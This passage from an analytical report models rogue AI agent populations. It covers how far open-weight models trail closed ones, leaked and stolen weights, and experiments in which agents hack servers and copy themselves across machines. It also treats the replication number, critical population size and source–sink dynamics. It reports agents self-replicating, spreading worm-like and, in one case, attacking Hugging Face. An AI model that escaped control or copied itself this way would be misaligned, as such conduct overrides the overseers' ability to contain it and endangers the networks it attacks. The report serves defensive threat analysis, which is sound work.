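A model can also matter without setting a record if it brings existing abilities to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier (the best models of any kind) within a year or less. Such a release might not tempt an established agent with plenty of computing power, but it could allow many more people to start founders. S may therefore differ between the two routes, since an established agent waits for a better model and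 a new founder may be waiting for one that runs on cheaper hardware.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open model on a given day is usually less capable than the best closed one. Researchers often express the difference as a lag, meaning the time since closed models first reached the open model's level. The lag shows how long defenders have had to prepare for the abilities that rogue agents can get without a leak.

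Epoch AI calculated the average lag between open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the open model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled their benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or eight ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models released more than eight months apart.

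The 5% rule is generous to open models, since it counts them as caught up even when they are probably still a little worse. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the open model needed the higher score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 points when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier with 153.5 points, but its lead may not have been significant.

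Epoch AI gives two reasons why even the stricter figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

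Other estimates mostly fall between two and six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also finds that open models double theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a single strong release can shift a doubling time, and cyber results show little sign of convergence.

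The lag also depends on when it is measured. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model on its release day with the closed models that had already reached its score. A Japanese summary of his project, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and it keeps growing daily until another open model sets a record. Release-day figures like Raschka's therefore look shorter than Epoch AI's average, which includes all the days between records.

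### The lag in hacking skills

Hacking skills matter more than most to a rogue population because it can use them to get computers, passwords and money. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

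It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from technically trained beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

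The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The second weakness might matter more for an agent operating on its own, which has to plan for weeks.

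The simulated networks in the tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models probably looked more dangerous than they would be against a well-run company. But AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and someone who built a harness specifically for one of them might get better results.

An agent might also choose a less capable open model because it is cheaper. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own services, so an agent renting its own hardware would pay a different amount.

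It is unclear whether the cyber lag is still shrinking. AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps made in April by the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Its method differs from AISI's, so the two figures do not prove that the lag has widened, but they also give no reason to think it is about to disappear.

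A model that trails by half a year can still do serious damage. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

### Leaked and stolen weights

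The best-known leak of a language model involved Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

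In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, soon confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The customer already had the files, so the leak did not require anyone to break into Mistral's systems.

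Hackers have also stolen weights. In October 2022 they breached NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image generation, and its image model was soon available online. All three models were far less capable than those of 2026, and LLaMA and miqu were weaker than the best closed models of their time. These cases show that leaked weights spread quickly and that developers cannot get them back, but they provide little evidence of how often a frontier laboratory might lose its best model.

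Thefts of frontier weights are hard to count because public leaks may be only some of them. The leaks of LLaMA, miqu and the NovelAI model became known because someone posted the weights publicly. A government or criminal group that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep them private, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not want to disclose it. OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack that its own agents began on Hugging Face in July.

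The two kinds of theft would also affect the inflow, F, differently. Anyone with enough hardware can start a founder after a public leak, but a private theft may produce none unless the thief deliberately releases agents, loses control of some, or has the weights stolen in turn, as happens with Agent-2 in Ånestrand's scenario.

### Unauthorised access and distillation

Reports of "stolen" AI often don't involve stolen weights. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models with unusually strong hacking skills. They could query the model but had no copy to run, so Anthropic could end their access by closing their accounts once it found them.

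An agent with such access could use a frontier model only until the company noticed. That may be long enough to find a way into a valuable network or to write better instructions for other agents.

Distillation falls somewhere between access and theft. The original weights stay with their owner, but the company doing the distilling gets a different model that has learned some of the same skills. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cyber-defence agency) accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the companies extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

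Distillation could still increase the supply to rogue populations if the companies then publish their weights. Abilities that began in a closed model would reach an open one a few months later, which would help explain why the general lag is so short. Distillation may work better for some skills than for others. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to demonstrate attacks, so they provide few examples to train on. If so, a leaked closed model would give rogue agents the skills that distillation fails to pass on.

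### Steady releases and a sudden leak

A leak can matter more than an ordinary release because it can make a closed model available before open models catch up. At the end of May 2026, the best open model scored 151.6 ECI points, while the best closed model in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. Anyone who obtained GPT-5.5 Pro's weights would have had a model almost eight points above the best open one. Earlier record-setting open models had each raised the top open score by less than two points.

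The advantage would fade as open models caught up. From Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6, the record among open models rose by 3.4 points in 83 days. At that pace, an eight-point lead lasts about six and a half months, close to the six-month lag that Epoch AI finds under its stricter rule. A leak therefore gives a rogue population abilities about half a year before it would probably have acquired them anyway.

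Suppose, for illustration, that one frontier model leaks every three years. Each leak gives an eight-point lead that shrinks steadily to zero over six and a half months, so the lead averages four points during that time and about 0.7 points over the full three years. Open releases at the pace above would add about 45 points in the same three years. Steady open releases therefore raise average ability far more than rare leaks do.

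But averages can hide the danger of a leak. If a jump of eight ECI points is enough to lift the replication number, R, from just below one to well above it, a population could multiply many times before open models caught up. A series of two-point steps could eventually push R above one too, but defenders would have more time to notice and respond. The ECI doesn't measure survival, and nobody knows how many points would be enough.

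The lag also gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI points out. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before an open model with similar skills comes out. Developers often give some notice too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, a release that TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. In those 12 days, anyone could test the model. With a leak, defenders might get no such time to prepare, particularly if the developer had not yet released the stolen model to anyone.

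Several obstacles would limit a leaked model's spread. Large hosting companies would probably refuse to offer it, so agents could not pay per request to use it, as they can with an open model. A frontier model may also need more hardware than most founders can afford, and a thief might obtain the weights without the software needed to run them efficiently. These obstacles would slow the arrival of founders more than they would slow an established agent with money and servers, which could benefit most from the leak.

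## How a new model changes an agent's ability to copy itself

A new model can change a rogue population's growth rate as well as its size, because the agents that run it may have a higher replication number, R.

Suppose 1,000 rogue agents each leave an average of 0.65 successors per generation (R = 0.65), and one founder arrives with a new model that lets it leave 1.65. After eight generations, the 1,000 have shrunk to about 32, and the founder's lineage has grown to about 55 on average. If all 1,000 had upgraded to the new model, they would number about 55,000. Whether a single release can raise R this much depends on how much better new models are at copying themselves, which several groups tested in 2026.

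### Palisade's test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) compared ten models on the same task for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The agents had to break into the machine that would hold the copy, whereas an earlier test had given agents access to it.

Each run used two isolated environments on a server with graphics cards. The researchers gave an agent in one environment the address of a website in the other and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model and its harness there, without further help. They tracked four milestones for the break-in (finding the website, obtaining a password, logging in and gaining full control of the machine) and four for the copying (finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model and getting it to answer requests). They counted a run as a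 success only if the new copy answered.

The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not do this because their weights stay on company servers, so these models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, instead. The table leaves out runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control | Made a working copy |
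|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made no working copies in 132 runs between them, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

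The first two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the two models have the same number of parameters and ran on the same hardware with the same harness. The older model made no working copies in 25 runs, and its successor made four in 31. If the two were equally good at copying themselves, all four successes would still come from the newer model about 9% of the time, so this difference could be luck. The newer model also broke in more often, in 25 of 31 runs compared with nine of 25, and that difference is much harder to explain by luck.

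Qwen3.6-27B has fewer parameters but did better still, producing 16 working copies in 48 runs. It also ran on a single A100, an older data-centre card that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent that switched to it from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would need no extra hardware.

All of these models now have successors. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of mid-November, so the best models may now score well above 81% on this test.

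### What the newer models did better

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs and started the model in 26, but the model answered in only six. Opus 4.6 completed nearly all of these steps. The gain from 6% to 81% over three releases therefore came from installing software, an ordinary skill that developers want their models to have. Removing hacking from a model's training data, as Moonshot says it partly did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would leave this skill in place.

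The test could not show whether Opus 4.6 is also better at hacking than Opus 4, because the targets were too easy. Each website had one simple weakness and no firewall or monitoring, and it kept login details where real websites rarely do. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own, but the criminals' agents could still become founders of a rogue population.

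Many of the open models' failures also had little to do with hacking. The agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in only ten of the 25 runs where it gained control. Air and colleagues blame most failures after that step on slow file transfers and on agents filling their context windows. The team had not tuned the harness for any open model, so a better harness might raise these success rates without new weights.

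Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate falls from 19% to 7% when those runs are included. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate falls from 33% to 27%. But the refusals were erratic. In two later stages of the experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused none of 114 runs and then 327 of 421. People also publish versions of open models with the refusals removed, so the rates that exclude refused runs are probably the better guide to what a rogue population could do.

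### Copies of copies

A lineage lasts only if copies can make copies of their own. Palisade tested this by saving the machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had taken over and using each as the starting point for an attack on a new target. The success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If an agent had only one attempt at each step, a chain of three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. The targets differed from step to step, so the decline does not prove that copies are worse than originals.

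In a second demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, and each copy launched the next attack without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This shows that three generations in a row are possible, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

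Claude's success rate applies only to the first generation, because the successors it installed ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If an agent running Opus 4.6 makes five attempts at its 81% success rate, it leaves about four successors. If each of those also makes five attempts, at Qwen's 19% success rate, it leaves 0.95 successors on average, and the lineage slowly dies out. One very capable agent can start several lineages at once, but the open weights it installs determine whether they last. A later open release could raise their R even if no closed model leaked.

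In most successful runs, the agents copied the weights directly from the first machine. In others, they noticed that the same weights were on Hugging Face and, unprompted, downloaded them from there. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. An agent that does this could just as easily download a newer model instead of the one it was asked to copy. Its successors might then be more capable than it is, without any training or copying error.

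### RepliBench and the tests before 2026

Agents had struggled with the copying step in 2025 too. AISI's *RepliBench*, which divides self-replication into the four abilities described earlier, tested them separately in 20 groups of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring was lenient because it measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time scores above 50%.

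The models failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a fake selfie and a matching identity document, and they struggled to get weights past realistic security. The paper, *RepliBench*, found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. AISI treats the tests mainly as a way to rule the danger out, because a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all may still fail when it has to do them in sequence.

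Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to figures AISI published in December 2025 and reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble keeping access to new computers, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The tasks were also easier than replication in real conditions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* labels them "simplified self-replication".

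### The Toronto worm

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study led from the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm controlled by an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each run lasted seven days, much longer than Palisade let copies spread. Copies on machines without a suitable card sent their queries to a model running elsewhere.

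Starting from one agent, the worm took over an average of 23.1 machines and launched working copies on 20.4 of them. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried the same machine later.

This network was also far easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. To run several experiments at once, the researchers let all the copies use a shared pool of graphics cards, so the main runs did not test whether the worm could install its own model. In a separate test with cards attached to the machines, the worm installed its model in 22 of 32 attempts.

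These results are not enough to estimate R. The starting agent and its 20.4 copies left an average of 0.95 successors each (20.4/21.4), but any outbreak that starts from one agent and then stops gives an average just below one, because every agent except the first is a successor of another. A constant R of about 1.5 would produce a similar total over five generations, but even that estimate would describe spread in a small network where the worm was using up the easy targets.

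In 66% of the study's failed takeovers, the agent found the weakness and chose a suitable approach but then wrote faulty code. Developers train each new model to make fewer such mistakes, so an ordinary improvement in programming would probably help the worm spread, though the study did not compare models to test this.

The agents could also gain abilities without new weights. Three machines had security flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts by reading published information about the flaws. Guan and colleagues note that earlier research had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. They attribute much of the worm's success to their harness, which supplied technical facts the model lacked and included special tools for installing copies. A release that looks harmless when its developer tests it with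 a basic harness may therefore be more useful to rogue agents a few months later.

### Household devices

Anthropic's October experiments, which ran small models on television boxes and similar devices, give some idea of how capable a model must be to copy itself from start to finish. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, the open model released in June, and stronger models completed it in tests where the researchers had removed some of the security. If the same held outside the laboratory, R on such devices would have been zero for agents running the weaker models and would have first risen above zero with GLM-5.2.

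GLM-5.2 is much too large for a television box, so the more important date is when a small model reaches the same level. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that this may be only months away. Anthropic projected it for the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that such a population might take days to double. That would be slower than Palisade's chain, which needed less than an hour per copy, but there are far more household devices than servers with data-centre cards. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real homes.

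### From success rate to R

R is the number of times a rogue agent tries to copy itself before someone removes it, multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose every agent makes five attempts, which is an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which succeeded 13% of the time in Palisade's test, R would be 5 × 0.13 = 0.65. With Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded 33% of the time, it would be 5 × 0.33 = 1.65. Over ten generations, 1,000 agents would shrink to about 13 in the first case and grow to about 150,000 in the second.

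If each agent makes five attempts to copy itself, R passes one when the success rate passes 20%. An improvement from 19% to 21% would make the population grow, even though it is smaller than an improvement from 1% to 13%, which would leave the population declining. The size of a benchmark improvement is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a rogue population unless R's starting value is also known.

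Defenders can respond by removing agents sooner. To keep R below one, they could allow each agent seven attempts if it ran the weaker model but only two if it ran the stronger one.

Palisade did too few runs to estimate R precisely, even assuming five attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the 13% rate is about 5% to 29%, which puts R between 0.26 and 1.4, so the weaker model's R could already be above one. For the 33% rate, the interval is about 22% to 47%, which puts R between 1.1 and 2.4.

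The calculation also assumes that the laboratory success rates hold outside the laboratory. If defended targets halved both rates, R would be about 0.33 for one model and 0.83 for the other, and neither population could sustain itself. Real defences might reduce success much more. They might also reduce it unevenly, so the better model kept most of its ability while the weaker one lost nearly all of it.

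The sooner an agent is detected, the fewer attempts it can make to copy itself. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's test, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that kept trying for ten days could make at least 240 attempts, and a 1% success rate would give an R of 2.4. But it would need 240 suitable targets. Few servers on the internet have the necessary graphics cards, and the researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding ones that an agent can both reach and break into. They gave their own agents the target's address. In a growing population, agents would also compete for the same machines, so R would fall as the easiest targets ran out.

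Cost matters most to agents that rent their computers. Renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour costs about $720 to $1,440 a month, and a copy that earns less than this soon stops running. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports a suggestion from Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the hardware and software to run powerful models. An agent there would have fewer steps to complete, so its R could be much higher than on the open internet.

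A new model could change the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If it were also better at avoiding detection and made eight attempts instead of five, R at a 33% success rate would rise from 1.65 to 2.64. A faster model might leave R unchanged and still make the population grow more quickly, because each generation would take less time.

### A critical population size

So far R has depended on the number of agents only when they compete for targets. R could also rise with the number of agents if they help one another. Biologists call this the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. When the effect is strong, a population below a critical size declines and one above it grows.

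Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published a mathematical model of this effect for rogue AI in October. In each period, all N agents work together on one attempt to gain access to more computing power. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If it does, each agent adds κ new agents on average, and in every period a fraction μ of the population is lost. The expected change in one period is

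N × (κp − μ).

The population grows if the success rate p is greater than the break-even rate μ/κ. If agents work alone, p depends only on each agent's ability, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they cooperate, p rises with the population size N, so a large population can pass the break-even rate even when a small one can't.

To work out how fast p rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the amount of work by a constant factor. They assume that it also solves a constant share of the cases that remain unsolved. It follows that every doubling of the work reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. If N agents can do N times the work of one agent, then

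1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where N₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Replacing p(N) with the break-even rate, p\*, and solving for N gives the critical size:

N\* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p\*)]^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, below the break-even rate of 20%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The test of 16 agents would suggest that the population cannot grow, but 500 of the same agents could.

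Suppose a better model raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes. The critical size becomes 16 × (0.85/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 90. A population of 200 rogue agents that had been declining would start to grow as soon as its members upgraded, even if no founder joined it.

The growth would be slow at first. If each success let every agent add one more agent on average, the population of 200 would shrink by about 2.4% per period before the upgrade and grow by about 2.2% per period after it. Defenders who counted the agents might need many periods to notice the change. They could cancel it by raising the fraction of agents they remove each period from 20% to about 24.4%, which would bring the critical size back to 463.

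Founders could have a similar effect by numbers alone. If the critical size were 463 and the population stood at 450, 20 founders would push it past that size if they found the existing agents and worked with them. A founder that hid from everyone, including other rogue agents, would not count towards the critical size.

Nobody has tested the model on a real population, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near the threshold. They compared their formula with OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of hacking skills. It fits reasonably well, but many other formulas would too, because each curve has only three points. Their estimates of β range from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example above, with a success rate of 10%, the critical size is about 1,800 if β is 0.025 and about 90 if it is 0.069. OpenAI has already run around 10,000 agents together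 on a mathematics problem, hundreds of times more than the largest group in the published hacking results.

The prediction of unlimited growth also depends on a successful attempt adding new agents in proportion to the number already there. This could be true if the agents found a flaw common to millions of devices, because each agent could then use it separately. If they broke into a single data centre, the number of new agents would instead depend on its size. In that case, losses would eventually catch up with additions, and the population would level off.

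Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if coordination becomes harder as the number of agents rises. In one version, the benefit of extra agents levels off, which moves the critical size in their example to about 550. If β is below about 0.026, there is no critical size. In another version, agents in large groups interfere with one another, and the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents. Agents could avoid that upper limit by splitting into smaller groups.

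## What steady inflow does to a population that would otherwise die out

If the replication number R is below one, every lineage of rogue agents eventually dies out, but the population as a whole can still last indefinitely if new founders keep arriving. Ecologists call such a population a sink and the supplier of its new members a source.

### The source–sink model

Cadotte describes the sink with a single equation. If there are N rogue agents now, the expected number in the next generation is

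R × N + F.

The first term counts the successors of the agents already present, and the second counts the founders that join them. The population stops changing when the sum equals N. Solving N = R × N + F gives the steady level:

N = F / (1 − R).

If each agent leaves 0.8 successors on average (R = 0.8) and ten founders arrive each generation, the population settles at 50. Those 50 agents leave 40 successors, and ten new founders bring the total back to 50. Tracing a single founder's lineage gives the same result. The founder counts as one agent in its own generation and leaves an average of 0.8 agents in the next, 0.64 in the one after, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − R), or five agents per founder, so ten founders per generation sustain a population of 50.

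The starting size makes no difference in the long run, because the gap between the population and its steady level shrinks to R times its previous size each generation. A population of 1,000 would fall to about 361 after five generations, 152 after ten and 61 after twenty. Without inflow it would fall to about 328 after five generations, so defenders could hardly tell the two cases apart at that stage, and a steep early decline is poor evidence that a population will die out.

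With ten founders per generation and an R of 0.8, the population settles at 50 agents. Halving the inflow to five founders halves that level to 25, and so does cutting R to 0.6. Halving the inflow always halves the steady level, but the effect of changing R grows as R approaches one. With ten founders per generation, the steady level is 100 agents at an R of 0.9, 200 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.99.

Counting agents therefore gives late warning of trouble. If each new release raises every agent's R by 0.04, starting from 0.8, and defenders do not respond, the first four releases raise the steady level from 50 to 63, 83, 125 and then 250. The fifth brings R to one, and the population no longer has a steady level.

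These figures are averages. Suppose that founders arrive at random and that each agent's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent, fairly rare events. A population that averages 50 would stay between about 26 and 74 in most generations. If only one founder arrived every ten generations, the average would be half an agent, and there would be no rogue agents about three-quarters of the time. Defenders could truthfully report eliminating such a population again and again, because each new founder could restart it.

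### Growing inflow and total burden

In Cadotte's main example, the inflow comes from a company's authorised agents, a small fraction of which produce unauthorised copies. If the company keeps expanding its authorised population, the inflow grows too, and the rogue population eventually grows at the same rate as the authorised one, even though R is below one.

If the inflow starts at ten founders and grows by 10% per generation, with R at 0.8, then after 24 generations about 98 founders arrive each generation and the population is about 330. The population doubles roughly every seven generations, even though every lineage in it will eventually die out. Cutting R to 0.6 would reduce the population to about 200 but leave the doubling time unchanged. Lengthening the doubling time would require slowing the growth of the inflow.

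Nobody has measured whether the inflow of rogue agents is growing. There are reasons to expect growth, since published models stay available after newer ones come out, and more people can run them as hardware gets cheaper.

Cadotte also adds up the population over time, counting each agent once for every generation in which it is present. He calls this total the cumulative burden. When R stays constant and below one, the expected burden over all future generations is

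(starting population + all founders that ever arrive) / (1 − R).

The burden is finite only if the total number of founders is finite. Suppose a population starts empty, with R at 0.8. If ten founders arrive in the first generation and the number halves each generation after that, 20 arrive in all and the burden is 100. If ten arrive in every generation, the burden eventually grows by 50 per generation, without limit.

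The total burden can grow without limit even if the inflow shrinks towards zero. If ten founders arrive in the first generation, ten divided by two in the second, ten divided by three in the third and so on, both the inflow and the population shrink towards zero, but the total number of founders has no upper limit. In practice, that total grows slowly. About 75 founders would arrive in the first 1,000 generations and only about seven in the next 1,000. Constant or growing inflow is a much more serious problem for defenders.

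The burden measures the number of agents, not the harm they do, which Cadotte treats as a separate question. One agent that attacks hospitals could do more damage than hundreds that write spam. An average can also hide rare disasters. If defenders know only that the population averages 50 agents, the chance of finding 500 or more at a given time could be as high as 10%. The chance would be far lower if founders arrived independently, but a popular release could bring many of them at once.

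### When a founder's lineage lasts

So far we have assumed that every agent has the same R. Palisade's replication tests showed large differences between models, which suggests that founders running a new model may do better than the agents already there. If a founder's R is above one, its lineage can last without further inflow, which biologists call establishment.

Even a founder with an R above one can fail, because defenders might happen to remove all of its first few copies. Let q be the probability that its lineage eventually dies out. This happens if the lineage of every one of its successors dies out, which has a probability of qᵏ for a founder with k successors. Averaging over all possible values of k, with Poisson-distributed successors, gives

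q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

If R, the average number of successors each member of a lineage leaves, is one or less, the lineage is certain to die out. If R is 1.2, about 69% of lineages eventually die out and about 31% establish themselves. Most failures come early. About 30% of founders leave no successors, and 58% of lineages have died out by the fifth generation.

The probability that all ten such founders fail is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one starts a lasting lineage is about 98%.

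| R of each founder | Chance that a founder establishes a lineage | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 9% | 63% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 58% | over 99.9% |

The Poisson distribution probably makes establishment look too easy. Rogue agents may vary widely in their success, with most failing to pay for a first server and a few leaving dozens of copies. Infectious diseases can spread this unevenly too. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson et al., 2013) describes the variation with a parameter k, set at 0.16 for an epidemic like SARS, where a few patients infected most of the others. With that much variation and an R of 1.2, a founder's chance of establishment drops from 31% to about 5%, and the chance that at least one of ten founders succeeds drops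 from 98% to 39%. But if ten founders arrive in every generation, the chance that at least one succeeds rises above 99% after ten generations.

A stream of founders would probably contain both weak and strong ones. If ten arrive per generation and one in 100 has an R of 1.2 while the rest have 0.8, a strong founder appears every ten generations on average. Since 31% of strong founders succeed, a lasting lineage starts about every 32 generations. Halving the inflow would double the wait to about 64 generations. To prevent lasting lineages altogether, defenders would have to push the strong founders' R below one.

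Suppression can therefore work against a steady stream of weak founders, though it leaves a permanent rogue population. Against a steady stream of strong founders, it eventually fails. The failure might not be obvious at first. A surviving lineage with an R of 1.2 averages about 20 members after ten generations, an increase within the normal fluctuations of a population that averages 50. After 20 generations, the lineage averages about 120.

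### Estimating R from the share of founders

Defenders need to know R to tell whether suppression is working, but they cannot watch every agent copy itself. They could instead estimate R by capturing a sample of agents and working out how each one started. In the source–sink model, the share of agents that are founders at the steady level, F/N, equals 1 − R. If ten of the 50 agents are founders, the share is 20% and R is 0.8.

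Epidemiologists use this method for diseases that people catch both from animals and from one another. Cauchemez and colleagues derived it from the length of chains of infection. When R is below one, a chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases on average, and exactly one came from an animal, so the share of cases that came from animals is 1 − R. This holds even if doctors detect very few cases, as long as they are equally likely to detect both kinds.

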